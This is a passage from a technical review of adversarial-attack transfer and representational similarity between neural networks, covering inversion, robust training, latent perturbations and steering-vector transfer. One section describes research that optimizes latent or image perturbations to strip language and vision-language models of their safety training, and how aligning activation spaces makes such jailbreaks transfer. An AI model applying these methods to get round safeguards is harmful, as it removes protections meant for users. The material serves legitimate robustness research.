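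*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) instead changed the objective, inverting each image on several networks and switching between them every few steps. Late-layer images from single networks were still unrecognizable, but images that matched the guide in several convolutional networks could look natural. The paper's explanation is that using several networks removes the invariances peculiar to one network and keeps those the task requires. Part of the improvement could be simply because an image that has to match the guide in several networks has less freedom to differ from it.

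A low STIR score between two standard networks is therefore good evidence that they have many invariances they don't share, but they may still share many others.

### Cat ears and cat tails

*If you've trained one you've trained them all* (2022), by Haydn Jones with Springer, Kenyon and Juston Moore, used inversion to correct similarity scores for the effect of features that tend to occur together.

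Jones (2022) gives the example of two networks that recognize cats in a blog post about the work, *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity*. One network has a neuron that responds only to cat ears, and the other has one that responds only to cat tails. Most pictures with ears also contain a tail, so the two neurons are highly correlated and CKA is high, even though the networks rely on entirely different parts of the animal.

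Inversion is supposed to separate the two features. It starts from a photograph of another class, such as a toucan, and changes it until the tail network's representation of it resembles that of a cat photograph. Adding ears would not bring the representation any closer to the cat's, so the search adds only a tail. When both networks process this toucan with a cat's tail, the tail neuron responds and the ear neuron doesn't.

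Jones's published code takes up to 2,000 steps per image and sets practically no limit on the total change. The researchers then computed CKA between the source and the target on the inverted images. The average CKA across nine architectures trained on ImageNet was 0.67 on ordinary validation images. Jones describes the similarity on inverted images as "actually quite low".

This score differs slightly from STIR, although Jones treats the two as the same measure, independently invented. STIR compares f_B(X) with f_B(X′). Jones's version compares f_A(X′) with f_B(X′), and since f_A(X′) is almost equal to f_A(X), this amounts to comparing A on ordinary images with B on inverted ones. If B ignored every change that A ignores, STIR would be 1, but Jones's score would only rise to the ordinary CKA, which averages 0.67. A low score is therefore evidence of unshared invariances only if it falls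 below the ordinary CKA.

The toucan example also fits robust networks better than standard ones. Klabunde and colleagues used the same kind of inversion in their 2025 study and printed examples from VGG-16 and DenseNet-161. With the standard networks, the inverted image looked almost exactly like the starting photograph. Parts of the guide appeared only with the robust networks, such as the fins and texture of a fish but not its dark background.

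For standard networks, an inverted image that starts from a photograph is much like the perturbations in the previous section that copy a guide's representation. For the same reason, low similarity on such images is weak evidence that the two networks use different features, such as ears in one and tails in the other.

### The modified universality hypothesis

Jones and colleagues' most important finding was that as an architecture became more robust, its similarity to every other architecture increased, however robust the other network was. They also report that robust networks overlap asymmetrically with standard networks of many architectures. This is consistent with the STIR scores, which were higher from a robust source to a standard target than in the other direction.

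From this they proposed a modified universality hypothesis, in which different architectures converge on a similar set of features under a strong enough constraint, such as robustness. Studying one robust network could then reveal something about all the others. Springer and colleagues had earlier emphasized the overlap between slightly robust networks and standard ones. The new hypothesis mainly concerns similarity among robust networks, and it implies that this similarity increases with robustness.

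It is less clear that robustness itself causes the convergence. Nanda and colleagues compared three ResNet18 networks, one trained with ordinary adversarial training and the others with two variants of it, TRADES and MART. The networks had similar accuracy with and without attacks, but the STIR scores between them were mostly around 0.5, compared with more than 0.9 between two networks that both used ordinary adversarial training. The scores for VGG16 were much higher, so the effect of the training method depends on the architecture.

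Feather and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. Among 25 adversarially trained vision networks, they found no significant correlation between robustness and how well people could recognize the inverted images (ρ = 0.31). They also built two versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. The first prevented a distortion called aliasing by filtering out fine detail before reducing the resolution inside the network. The second began with fixed filters modeled on the primate visual cortex, plus noise added during training. Inverted images from intermediate layers of the first version were significantly easier for other networks to classify than those from the second. Two networks can therefore resist attacks equally well and still differ in how many of their invariances other networks share.

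Robust networks might also score as highly similar partly because their representations are simpler. *Understanding Robust Learning Through the Lens of Representation Similarities* (Cianfarani et al., 2022) found that the representations of robust networks were less specialized than those of standard ones. If robust training leaves each network with fewer distinctive features, two robust networks could score as more alike without sharing any more features.

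### Robust networks that give different answers

Klabunde and colleagues tested the modified hypothesis on more datasets and with more measures. They compared seven convolutional architectures on ImageNet1k (the 1,000-class version of ImageNet) and CIFAR-10, and four on ImageNet100, which has 100 of those classes. The robustness parameter ranged from 0 to 3 on the two ImageNet datasets and from 0 to 1 on CIFAR-10. The two networks in each comparison had the same parameter value.

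Besides CKA, Procrustes similarity and nearest-neighbor overlap, they used representation topology divergence, which, roughly, compares how the points in two representations connect into clusters and loops. They applied all four measures to the last hidden layer, on both ordinary and inverted images.

As robustness rose, two networks put a smaller share of ordinary images in the same class on average, whereas networks that had converged completely should give the same answers. Comparing the full set of class probabilities also showed no sign of convergence, and the results varied more from pair to pair.

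Robust training reduces accuracy, which makes this harder to interpret. As the robustness parameter rose from 0 (standard training) to 3, accuracy on ImageNet1k fell from 69.8% to 53.1% for ResNet-18 and from 77.9% to 69.7% for the largest network, a Wide ResNet-50-4. Because their accuracies differ, these two networks could agree on at most 91.9% of images in their standard versions and 83.4% in their most robust versions.

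Klabunde and colleagues show that the observed agreement was well below the maximum that the networks' accuracies allowed, so differences in accuracy did not force it down. But robust networks also make more mistakes, and with 1,000 classes, two wrong answers can differ in many ways. Measured against the full range from the lowest possible agreement to the highest, agreement rose with robustness. Klabunde and colleagues give this result less weight because they consider the lowest possible value unrealistic. The low observed agreement still counts against the strict claim that robust networks are interchangeable, but it is weaker evidence that networks become less alike as they become more robust.

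The results on hidden representations depended on the dataset and on the images:

| Dataset | Similarity on ordinary images | Similarity on inverted images |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet1k | Rises with robustness | Rises with robustness |
| ImageNet100 | High, but only neighbor overlap has a significant trend | Rises with robustness |
| CIFAR-10 | Lower, and only neighbor overlap has a significant trend | Rises with robustness |

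The four measures mostly agreed within each dataset, so Jones and colleagues' result on ImageNet1k was not an artifact of CKA. But the result did not generalize to the other datasets, at least for ordinary images.

Factors other than a failure of the hypothesis might explain this. Similarity on ImageNet100 was already high, which left less room for a rise, and four architectures give only six pairs at each level of robustness. The CIFAR-10 networks differed greatly in accuracy, which ranged from 81.5% to 94.2% for the standard networks and from 57.5% to 86.1% at a parameter of 1. Two networks with such different accuracies might have dissimilar representations even if fully trained networks would converge.

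The rise on inverted images is the more consistent finding. On ImageNet1k and CIFAR-10, robust networks also gave the same answers as each other on inverted images more often than standard networks did. However, Klabunde and colleagues changed each starting photograph in only three steps, compared with 2,000 in Jones's code, so their inverted images may match the guides less closely. How closely they match could also vary with robustness.

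### Retraining the final layer

On ImageNet1k, the most robust networks had more similar representations than standard networks did, but they agreed less often on ordinary images. Klabunde and colleagues looked for the source of this disagreement.

The researchers tested whether the average similarity hid some images that the networks represent very differently, and whether these were the images the networks disagreed about. For networks with a robustness parameter of 3, they separated the images on which a pair agreed from those on which it disagreed. By CKA, Procrustes and the topological measure, the representations were more similar for the images on which the networks disagreed. Neighbor overlap was slightly lower for those images, but the medians differed by less than one neighbor out of ten.

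That left the final layer, which turns the representation into class scores. Klabunde and colleagues replaced this layer in each of the most robust networks with a new linear layer, and trained only the new layer on the ordinary ImageNet1k images for 30 epochs, or passes through the data. The retrained networks were less accurate than the originals and lost some of their robustness. Lower accuracy usually reduces agreement, yet these networks agreed with one another more often than either the original robust networks or the standard ones did. The exceptions were pairs that included ResNet-18, whose retrained version performed poorly.

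This is better evidence for shared features than a similarity score alone, because it shows that similar training on top of the different representations can lead to similar answers. (Model stitching, which connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, relies on the same idea.) It also suggests that much of the disagreement between robust networks comes from how they use their features. Klabunde and colleagues propose that the final layers diverge because the representations become similar too late in training for the final layers to converge.

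However, they trained new final layers only for the robust networks. If new final layers also made standard networks agree more, part of the gain would come from training every final layer in the same simple way rather than from robust representations.

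## Perturbations added directly to a hidden layer

The attacks described so far change the image and let each network compute its own activations. A latent perturbation leaves the image alone and adds a vector to the activations of a hidden layer. A vector that works on one network rarely works on a separately trained one, because the two networks use different coordinates even when they arrange inputs in much the same way. Researchers who first fit a map between the networks' coordinates have transferred many latent directions, which is good evidence that the networks share features. Results are mixed for directions found by optimization.

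### Changing the input or changing the activations

A latent perturbation is added directly to a hidden layer, whereas a feature disruption attack changes pixels and uses the hidden layer only as its objective. A feature disruption attack therefore produces an image, which any network can process. A latent perturbation is a list of numbers, one for each unit in a particular layer of a particular network. Adding it to another network makes sense only if the same direction has the same meaning there, and it is impossible if the two layers have different sizes.

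*Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation* (2021) counts the input as layer 0, so an ordinary adversarial perturbation is a special case of a latent one. Layer 0 is the only layer whose coordinates are guaranteed to match across networks, since every network receives the pixels in the same order.

The two kinds of perturbation also test different parts of a network. The layers up to l affect how far an image change shifts the activations at layer l, while only the layers after l affect how far a latent perturbation at layer l shifts the output.

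A feature disruption attack can transfer between networks whose feature coordinates differ. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), a study of attacks on models that control robots, assumes that the target's features are a linear function of the source's, apart from a residual. If an image change moves the source's features by a distance s, it moves the target's by at least σs − r, where σ is the smallest singular value of the linear map and r is the largest possible change in the residual. For a rotation, σ is 1, so nearly the whole effect carries over if r is small. But the assumption has to hold for perturbed images as well as ordinary ones, and a transfer experiment is supposed to test whether it does.

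### Two networks that compute the same function

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, by Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, contains a short proof of the difference, based on the pair of equivalent networks from the background section. The first network computes

f(x) = w · φ(x),

where φ(x) is a vector of H activations and w holds the weights that turn them into a single output. The second network has activations Q⁻¹φ(x) and output weights Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. The two matrices cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input, and any attack on the input transfers perfectly.

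If an attacker instead adds a vector d to the activations, the first network's output changes by w · d and the second's by

(Qᵀw) · d = w · Qd.

The harm from a given d is equal when w · Qd = w · d, that is, when d and Qd have the same component along w. Gupta and colleagues give the condition as wᵀQ = wᵀ, which is necessary only if the harm must be equal for every possible d.

Suppose w = (1, 0) and Q turns (a, b) into (a + b, b). Then wᵀQ is (1, 1), so the strict condition fails. The perturbation (1, 0) still changes both networks' outputs by 1, but (0, 1) changes only the second network's output, also by 1.

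The strict condition does apply to the strongest attack when Q is a rotation. A vector d along w changes the first network's output more than any other vector of the same length. A rotation preserves length, so Qd has the same component along w as d only if Qd = d.

### How much harm survives a random rotation

Gupta and colleagues next choose Q uniformly at random from all rotations and reflections, and compute the strongest attack of a given length on the first network. The transfer ratio R is the harm to the second network divided by the harm to the first:

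R = w · Qw / ‖w‖².

R is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. Since Qw points in a uniformly random direction, R has the same distribution as one coordinate of a random unit vector in H dimensions. It is as likely to be negative as positive, so its mean is 0, and half the time the attack pushes the second network's output in the opposite direction to the one intended. The squares of all H coordinates add up to 1, so R² averages 1/H. The mean of |R| is about √(2/(πH)).

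With 512 units, the mean size is 0.035, and with 4,096 units it is 0.012. Gupta and colleagues describe the harm as falling exponentially with the number of dimensions, but their own formula gives a much slower decline, in which four times as many units only halve the average. The exponential result concerns the probability of strong transfer:

Pr(|R| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−(H − 1)t² / 2).

In a layer of 512 units, the chance of a ratio of at least 0.5 in either direction is below 10⁻²⁷. For a ratio of at least 0.1, the bound is 0.16, so the theorem does not rule out weak transfer.

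Rotations don't change linear CKA, which is exactly 1 for all these pairs of networks, so two networks can have a perfect score and practically no latent transfer. Latent perturbations can also transfer fully when the score is lower. In the earlier example of a layer with two units, rescaling one of them by a factor of 10 lowered linear CKA to 0.71. If the output depends only on the other unit, every latent perturbation still harms both networks equally.

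A random rotation is not always a realistic model of how two trained networks differ. In most image classifiers, a nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, so an arbitrary rotation before that function would change what the network computes. *Convergent Learning* (2015) notes that reordering the units would not change the computation, provided that their outgoing weights move with them. Random reordering can also disrupt a perturbation much less than random rotation does. For example, a perturbation that raises every unit by the same amount stays the same in any order.

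Rotations are a better model for transformers than general linear maps. A transformer rescales its activations in a normalization step before each later block uses them. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) shows that, with this normalization, the next layer can compensate for a rotation or a uniform scaling, but not for a linear map that stretches some directions more than others.

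### Ten image classifiers

Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 to about 95% accuracy, varying only the random seed. They took 20 images from one class and searched for a single perturbation that would make a network assign them to a chosen wrong class. They computed the perturbation on one, three, five or seven networks at once, adding it either to the pixels or to the activations at layer 1, 5, 7 or 9. An attack on another network succeeded if that network predicted the chosen class.

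The pixel perturbations worked about as often on new networks as on the source networks, or slightly less often. The latent perturbations worked on the source networks but had little or no success on new ones, though those at layer 1 did occasionally transfer. Allowing larger perturbations made the attack stronger on the source networks but did not improve transfer.

Attacking more networks at once did not help either, which fits networks with unrelated coordinates better than networks whose best attack directions are slightly aligned. If the best attack directions of any two networks had a cosine of just 0.1, then in the linear model above, an attack computed on one network would have 10% of its full effect on a new one. An attack along the average of seven networks' best directions would have 21%, because averaging strengthens whatever the directions have in common. If the coordinates are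 unrelated, averaging still produces an attack that works on all seven networks, at about 38% of full strength, but it does not improve the effect on an eighth.

The success of the pixel attacks is less informative, because their perturbations may have been large enough to add recognizable parts of the chosen class to the picture. The limits on perturbation size ranged from 0.25 to 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the smallest limit is about 64/255, four times the limit that Wang and colleagues consider too generous.

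Gupta and colleagues suggest that layer 1 transferred best because the representations have not yet diverged much there. The spatial layout of convolutional layers may also contribute. Each unit responds to a known position in the image, so positions match across two networks even if the features at each position are in a different order. A random rotation would also destroy this match, so the proof may underestimate transfer at early layers.

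### Language models and vision-language models

Gupta and colleagues found the same contrast in language models. They optimized vectors that enter a model alongside its word vectors to weaken its safety training. They used eight models in three groups, and all the models in a group had the same number of units per layer. Vectors that worked on one model almost always failed on the others, although earlier researchers had found that attacks written as text can transfer between models.

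The latent attacks did transfer among 13 versions of one Llama model that had been trained further on three different datasets. When two versions processed the same text, the average cosine similarity between their activations was above 0.9 and CKA was above 0.99. For independently developed models, the average cosine similarity was below 0.05, while CKA ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99. Some of these pairs thus had nearly perfect CKA but almost perpendicular activations, as we would expect from the rotation argument.

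But the highest CKA scores are probably inflated. The paper's formula doesn't subtract each unit's mean, so a large average activation pushes the score toward 1. The comparison also used only 100 texts for layers with thousands of units, which tends to raise the score too. Murphy and Brostow used a version of CKA corrected for small samples and found an average score of 0.76 for late-layer activations in language models from different families. That is still high, considering that latent attacks almost never transfer between such networks.

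The 13 Llama versions are also alike in nearly every other respect, so their behavior doesn't prove that matching coordinates caused the transfer. Gupta and colleagues say only that geometric alignment is one sufficient condition for transfer.

Gupta and colleagues use the same idea to explain a puzzle about vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Two earlier studies had found that image perturbations that make one such model ignore its safety training do not work on others, but Gupta and colleagues showed that text attacks can transfer between models. In the models they studied, a component called a projector converts the output of an image network into vectors that the language model can use. Each model has its own projector, and after this step no two models had similar activations for the same images. They conclude that a changed image acts on the language model like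 a latent perturbation. When they optimized the perturbation directly on the projector's output vectors, it did transfer.

This explanation goes beyond the proof. The proof shows that input changes, including changes to images, transfer perfectly between networks that compute the same function. If image attacks fail to transfer, the models must respond differently to the perturbed images, and different coordinates alone cannot cause that.

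### Fitting a map between two networks

If different coordinates are the only obstacle, a researcher should be able to remove it by translating between them:

1. Feed the same ordinary inputs to both networks and record the activations h_A and h_B.
2. Find the matrix M and the constant vector b for which Mh_A + b is closest to h_B on average.
3. Choose a direction d in network A, using other data.
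4. Add Md to the activations of network B. The constant b is unnecessary because d is a difference between activations.

For the two networks in the proof, step 2 recovers Q⁻¹ if the recorded activations vary in every direction. The second network's output then changes by w · QQ⁻¹d = w · d, the same amount as the first network's output.

Most tests of this idea use steering vectors, which researchers add to a language model's activations to push its output toward some property, such as a positive tone. *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues, 2025) used learned maps to transfer interventions that remove hidden triggers or make a model refuse harmful requests. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) describes steering large models with vectors from small ones. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of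 Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that vectors from Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters mostly had similar effects in a Llama model with 8 billion. Its map between models came from the vectors that each model uses to score possible next words, not from hidden activations.

In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) found less consistent results when they took vectors that make a small Gemma model answer in another language and transferred them to a larger Gemma model. For some languages the transferred vector worked about as well as the larger model's own, and for others it hardly worked at all, with few cases in between. Because the two models come from the same family, they may have had similar training data, which would make transfer easier.

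Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They fitted the maps on 12,800 neutral texts, then transferred directions for truthfulness and sentiment. For a fair comparison, they scaled the directions so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. The transferred directions had between 44% and 93% of the effect of the target model's own directions.

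They also transferred probes, which detect a concept from the activations without changing them. The probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance, and in 11 of 12 cases this was more than the steering directions kept. So a concept can be readable from a model's activations even where pushing along the translated direction has a much weaker effect. Some of the loss may come from the maps, which explained only 13% to 47% of the variance in activations on the concept texts.

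*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) cites an experiment by Agarwal (2026) on all 20 ordered pairs of five models. Translated directions had a success rate of 71.0%, compared with 65.7% for a baseline, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14).

### How far a rotation is enough

A general linear map between two layers of 4,096 units has nearly 17 million parameters, so a good fit alone means little. Murphy and Brostow restricted the map to a single rotation and tested it on words they had not used to fit it.

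For each word, the researchers computed the direction at a hidden layer that most increases a language model's tendency to produce that word, averaged over many contexts. They fitted a rotation between two models' directions for 6,000 words and used it to transfer the directions for 300 others. They then examined side effects, since pushing a model toward "dog" should also increase its tendency to produce "puppy" more than "carburetor". The table shows the correlation between the side effects of the transferred direction and those of the receiving model's own direction, averaged over 56 ordered pairs of models from different families.

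| Map | Halfway through the model | Near the end |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Best linear map | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Linear map between output word vectors | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Rotation fitted on mismatched words | 0 or below | 0 or below |

The rotation does nearly as well as the best linear map, so for these directions the models differ mostly by a rotation, as the proof assumes. The scores with mismatched words show that a rotation cannot produce such agreement from unrelated directions. But the third row shows that much of the agreement already exists in the vectors that score output words. The hidden layers add the most agreement between 20% and 33% of the way through the model, where the rotation scored about 0.85 and the output vectors at most 0.48.

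Murphy and Brostow also transferred vectors between language models and 19 image classifiers that had never processed text. In all 437 pairings, and in both directions, the transferred vector raised the score of the intended class or word. The effect was only 20% to 23% as large as that of the receiving network's own vector, and about two-thirds of the rise in class scores also went to closely related classes. These networks therefore seem to share broad categories more than specific ones. Image networks trained without labels did not show this agreement, although their activations did resemble those of language models.

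When a map fitted on some concepts works for others, the second network has a direction with a similar effect on its later layers, and the same map relates the two networks' directions across concepts. The untranslated vector therefore failed because the networks use different coordinates, not because the second network lacks the feature. The experiment bypasses the earlier layers, so it doesn't show that the networks compute the feature from their inputs in the same way. The second network may also have many features that no translated direction reaches. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) adds that a map trained to make the second network produce the right outputs needs to find only a few activations that work, so its success doesn't mean that both networks perform the task in the same way. This objection is weaker for maps fitted on neutral texts or on other words.

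### Directions found by optimization

Most steering vectors are averages over many ordinary examples. An attack instead searches for the direction with the largest effect, and that direction may be harder to translate from one network to another.

In *Understanding Visual Concepts Across Models*, Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2024) tested something close to adding a perturbation to a hidden layer. They used an image generator, an object detector and an image classifier, all of which take text prompts. For each of 40 visual concepts, they optimized a new word vector that made one model generate, detect or classify the concept. They then transferred the vector to another model with a linear map fitted on more than 40,000 words in both models' vocabularies.

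The new vectors mostly lost their effect in other models. In the best case, vectors from the classifier reached 84% of the performance of vectors optimized for the generator. Vectors from the detector never exceeded 30% in either the classifier or the generator.

Trabucco and colleagues also forced each vector to stay close to the vector for an unrelated word. A vector very close to "strawberry" could still make the generator draw a sombrero, but after transfer it behaved like "strawberry". In the generator's text network, the early layers still processed it as "strawberry", and only the last layers produced the sombrero. The optimization had apparently exploited a peculiarity of those last layers, much as an adversarial perturbation does.

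A map fitted on ordinary data may fail to translate a direction in which ordinary activations hardly vary, even if both networks are sensitive to it. *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (2023) found that the top principal components of different image networks, the directions in which their activations vary most, correspond closely. The fit has little information about low-variance directions, and the usual penalty on large weights shrinks the map's predictions there toward zero. So if a perturbation fails to transfer after alignment, the second network may lack the sensitivity, or the map may only be wrong in that direction.

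*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a later version of Gupta and colleagues' paper, reports that aligning the representation spaces restored transfer for latent attacks on language models and for image attacks on vision-language models. It also extends the negative result for unaligned classifiers to ImageNet. Alignment could be tested on the ten CIFAR-10 networks by fitting a map between each pair at layer 5 and applying it to the optimized perturbations. If the mapped perturbations then worked on the other network, the two would share some of the weaknesses that an attacker looks for, as well as the features that vary in ordinary images.

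## Comparing similarity scores and transfer rates across many model pairs

Most of the experiments so far compared a few networks closely. With dozens of networks, researchers can test whether attacks transfer best between the pairs that score as most similar. For CKA, the evidence that they do is weak. A study of 20 image classifiers found no consistent relationship between CKA and transfer rates. A more recent study found a strong one among closely related language models, but much of it probably reflects how easy each model is to attack.

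### Transfer as a similarity score

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, don't compare hidden layers at all. They treat the transfer rate itself as a measure of similarity, which they call SAT (similarity by attack transferability). For networks A and B, they take n images that both classify correctly, perturb each image once to fool A and once to fool B, and show each result to the other network. The score is

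SAT(A, B) = log max{c, 100 · (n_AB + n_BA) / 2n},

where n_AB is the number of images perturbed using A that B gets wrong, and n_BA is the number perturbed using B that A gets wrong. The small constant c keeps the logarithm defined when nothing transfers. If A's attacks fool B on 30% of the images and B's attacks fool A on 10%, the average is 20% and the score is log 20, or 3.00. The maximum is log 100, or 4.61.

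Hwang and colleagues computed this for every pair among 69 ImageNet classifiers, all with accuracies between 79% and 83% so that large differences in accuracy would not distort the comparison. They used 5,000 images and an untargeted attack that took 50 steps against the source model's output, with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

They also trained or collected many copies of two designs, ResNet-50 and ViT-S (a small transformer), to measure how much training alone changes the score. The percentages in the table are the average scores converted back into transfer rates.

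| What differs between the networks | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
| Learning rate and similar settings | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
| Training regime | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |

Across all 69 architectures, the average log transfer rate was 2.73, which corresponds to a transfer rate of about 15%. Percentages computed this way are geometric means, which are lower than ordinary means whenever the rates vary. For two model pairs with transfer rates of 5% and 45%, the geometric mean is 15% and the ordinary mean is 25%.

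The networks in the "training regime" row differed in how the training images were altered, in whether they learned from labels, and in some cases in the training data. These changes reduced transfer far more than a new random seed did, but less than a change of architecture did. Even between ResNet-50s that differed only in their seed, roughly three in ten attacks failed to transfer.

### Base architecture and input layer

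To find out which parts of a design matter, Hwang and colleagues described each network by 13 components, such as its activation function and type of normalization. They trained a regression model to predict SAT from the components on which two networks differ, then shuffled one component at a time and measured how much the predictions changed.

The base architecture (such as convolutional network or transformer) mattered most. The stem, the first layer or layers to process the pixels, mattered about as much as normalization, activation functions and attention. Depth-wise convolution, a form of convolution that needs less computation, made little difference. These components tend to occur together, since most transformers use the same normalization and activation function, so the regression can't separate their effects cleanly.

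Hwang and colleagues also sorted the networks into ten clusters by SAT, and the stem seems to explain some surprising placements. ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network, fell into a cluster of mostly transformers that also begin by cutting the image into squares of 4 × 4 pixels. ViT-S, which uses 16 × 16 squares, shared a cluster with two networks that have a similar stem but no attention. The larger ViT-B, which uses 32 × 32 squares, fell into a different cluster with several convolutional networks.

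This makes it harder to draw conclusions about hidden features. A perturbation has to pass through the stem before it reaches the middle layers, so two networks with similar middle layers might still score low because their stems process the pixels differently.

### What SAT predicts, and what it leaves out

If SAT captures a real similarity, it should help to predict how much networks gain from being combined in an ensemble, which averages their outputs and helps most when they make different mistakes. Hwang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.32 between SAT and the ensemble's reduction in error over all 2,346 pairs. SAT therefore accounts for only about a tenth of the variation, though they call the correlation strong. Ensembles of five networks from a single cluster reduced the error by 12.58%. Ensembles of five from different clusters reduced it by 14.11%, only slightly more than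 five chosen at random, at 14.01%.

Hwang and colleagues also trained a small transformer to imitate each of 25 teacher networks. Among transformer teachers, a higher SAT tended to go with a better student (a correlation of 0.70, though p = 0.078). Among the other teachers, the correlation was −0.51. They suggest that similar teachers are easier to follow, while very different ones help by keeping the student from overfitting.

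SAT's main limitation for studying shared features is that its attack targets the source's output, and its score counts only wrong answers, not changes in the target's hidden layers. Hwang and colleagues interpret SAT as a comparison of decision boundaries, the surfaces in image space where a network's answer changes. That interpretation assumes an attack that stops just past the source's boundary, but theirs keeps increasing the source's loss for as long as the limit allows.

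In an appendix, Hwang and colleagues check whether the choice of attack matters. On eight of the networks, SAT computed with AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, had a correlation of 0.98 with the original. They report a similar result for BIA, the most relevant attack here because it trains a generator to disrupt a source network's middle-layer features. However, they used only generators that BIA's developers had already trained, and they give no coefficient in the text. This weakly supports the idea that middle-layer attacks would rank pairs of networks in the same way.

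SAT also averages the two directions of transfer, so it can't show an asymmetry like the one Inkawhich and colleagues found between VGG19 and DenseNet121. When Hwang and colleagues used attacks in only one direction, the resulting score had a correlation of 0.82 with the full score, so one direction predicts about two-thirds of the variation in the two-way average.

### Correcting for robust targets

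A transfer rate also depends on how easily the target network is fooled. Hwang and colleagues left adversarially trained networks out of their main comparison because they are less accurate. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, five adversarially trained ResNet-18s averaged a score of 3.15, or 23%, which Hwang and colleagues compare with the 3.27 for ResNet-50s trained in different ways. But even direct attacks often fail on adversarially trained networks, so 23% is closer to the maximum possible rate than it would be for normally trained networks.

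Wang and colleagues correct for this by dividing the transfer rate by the success rate of a direct attack on the target. At 4/255, a simple iterative attack transferred between four adversarially trained architectures 5.8% of the time on average, while direct attacks on them succeeded between 14.2% and 42.0% of the time. The corrected transfer rate averages about 18%. Attacks from a standard ResNet-50 transferred to three other standard designs 2.8% of the time, and the correction hardly changes this rate because direct attacks on standard networks nearly always work. The correction therefore widens the gap between adversarially trained and standard networks from a factor of two to a factor of about six.

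Their results also limit the claim that architecture matters more than training. Attacks from a standard ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only 0.4% of the time, and attacks in the other direction succeeded 5.6% of the time. So attacks may rarely transfer even when two networks have the same architecture. Hwang and colleagues' ranking holds for the kinds of training they compared, which did not include adversarial training.

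Wang and colleagues also compare networks' sensitivity without running an attack. For each pixel value, they record whether increasing it would raise the network's loss (+1), lower it (−1) or have almost no effect (0). They then compute the cosine similarity between the resulting maps for two networks. The maps of standard networks were noisy and had little similarity. In adversarially trained networks of different designs, the sensitive pixels were concentrated on the meaningful parts of the picture. This kind of score measures something much closer to what transfer depends on than CKA does.

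### CKA and transfer among 20 classifiers

*Disrupting Adversarial Transferability in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) trained pairs of convolutional networks with the same architecture on handwritten digits, controlling the distance between their weights, and found no correlation between that distance and adversarial transfer. The two networks' late-layer features were strongly correlated however far apart the weights were, on both ordinary and perturbed images, so features can be similar even when weights are not. Because the correlations were high for every pair, they can't show whether more similar features lead to more transfer.

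Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, measured CKA between 20 convolutional networks, from the early AlexNet to large recent designs, and compared the networks under 14 attack settings. CKA ranged from 0.32 to 0.57, with a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.05.

These scores are low and close together, probably because each one averages CKA over every pair of layers, including the first layer of one network with the last layer of the other. Even a network compared with itself would usually score well below 1 by this method. The highest score, 0.57, was for SqueezeNet1_1 and MNASNet0_5, two small networks of different design. One would expect VGG16 and VGG19 to be more alike than that pair, since VGG19 mainly adds a few more layers of the same kind.

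Klause and Bunzel therefore also tried a version that averages only over layers at similar relative depths. Its scores ranged more widely, from 0.40 to 0.75, and were higher for networks from the same family, but they predicted transfer no better.

For each source network and attack, four kinds of correlation were calculated between the source's similarity to the other 19 networks and the attack's transfer rate to them. Similarity and transfer were possibly related when the source was AlexNet, a VGG or a DenseNet, but not when it was a ResNet or a RegNet. No attack showed a consistent correlation across sources. The correlations are reported as absolute values, so a high value could also mean that attacks transferred less between more similar networks.

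Twenty sources and 14 settings give 280 correlations of each kind, so some high values are unsurprising. If the correlations were independent, about 14 of each kind would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. Klause and Bunzel examined the correlations above 0.8 and found no pattern. AlexNet produced some of the largest, yet the transfer rates of attacks computed on it varied by only 7 points across targets. They conclude that correlations like these come from the small differences in both similarity scores and transfer rates.

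### What did the study count as success?

Klause and Bunzel never define a successful attack, and several of their figures are hard to believe if success means fooling the target. Direct attacks succeeded 87% of the time on average, but most transferred attacks did better. The table gives some of the average rates for transferred attacks.

| Attack | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative attack on the output (PGD) | 46% | 75% |
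| One-step attack (FGSM) | 64% | 83% |
| Carlini–Wagner L2 | 93% | 93% |
| DeepFool | 92% | not listed |
| Boundary Attack | not listed | 94% |

The targeted attacks do better here, even though causing any wrong answer should be much easier than causing a particular one. DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and Boundary Attack look for the smallest change that fools the source model, which leaves little margin for fooling other models, so they should be among the worst at transferring. In Wang and colleagues' tests, even the iterative attack at 16/255 transferred from a standard ResNet-50 to three other designs only 6.2% of the time when untargeted, and never when targeted.

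Most of the figures would make sense if they were the share of images that the target still classified correctly. The iterative untargeted attack would then be the most damaging, as one would expect, and the minimal attacks would hardly transfer. This reading would also explain why the target reported as most vulnerable was a large RegNet (87%), while those reported as most resistant were SqueezeNet (68%) and AlexNet (71%), two of the least accurate networks in the group. This is only an inference, and it doesn't explain the 87% for direct attacks. If it is right, Klause and Bunzel's finding that larger networks are more vulnerable to transferred attacks should be reversed.

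The lack of a consistent correlation holds whichever reading is correct, because replacing every rate with 100% minus that rate changes only the sign of a correlation, and the reported correlations are absolute values.

### A decision tree with over 90% accuracy

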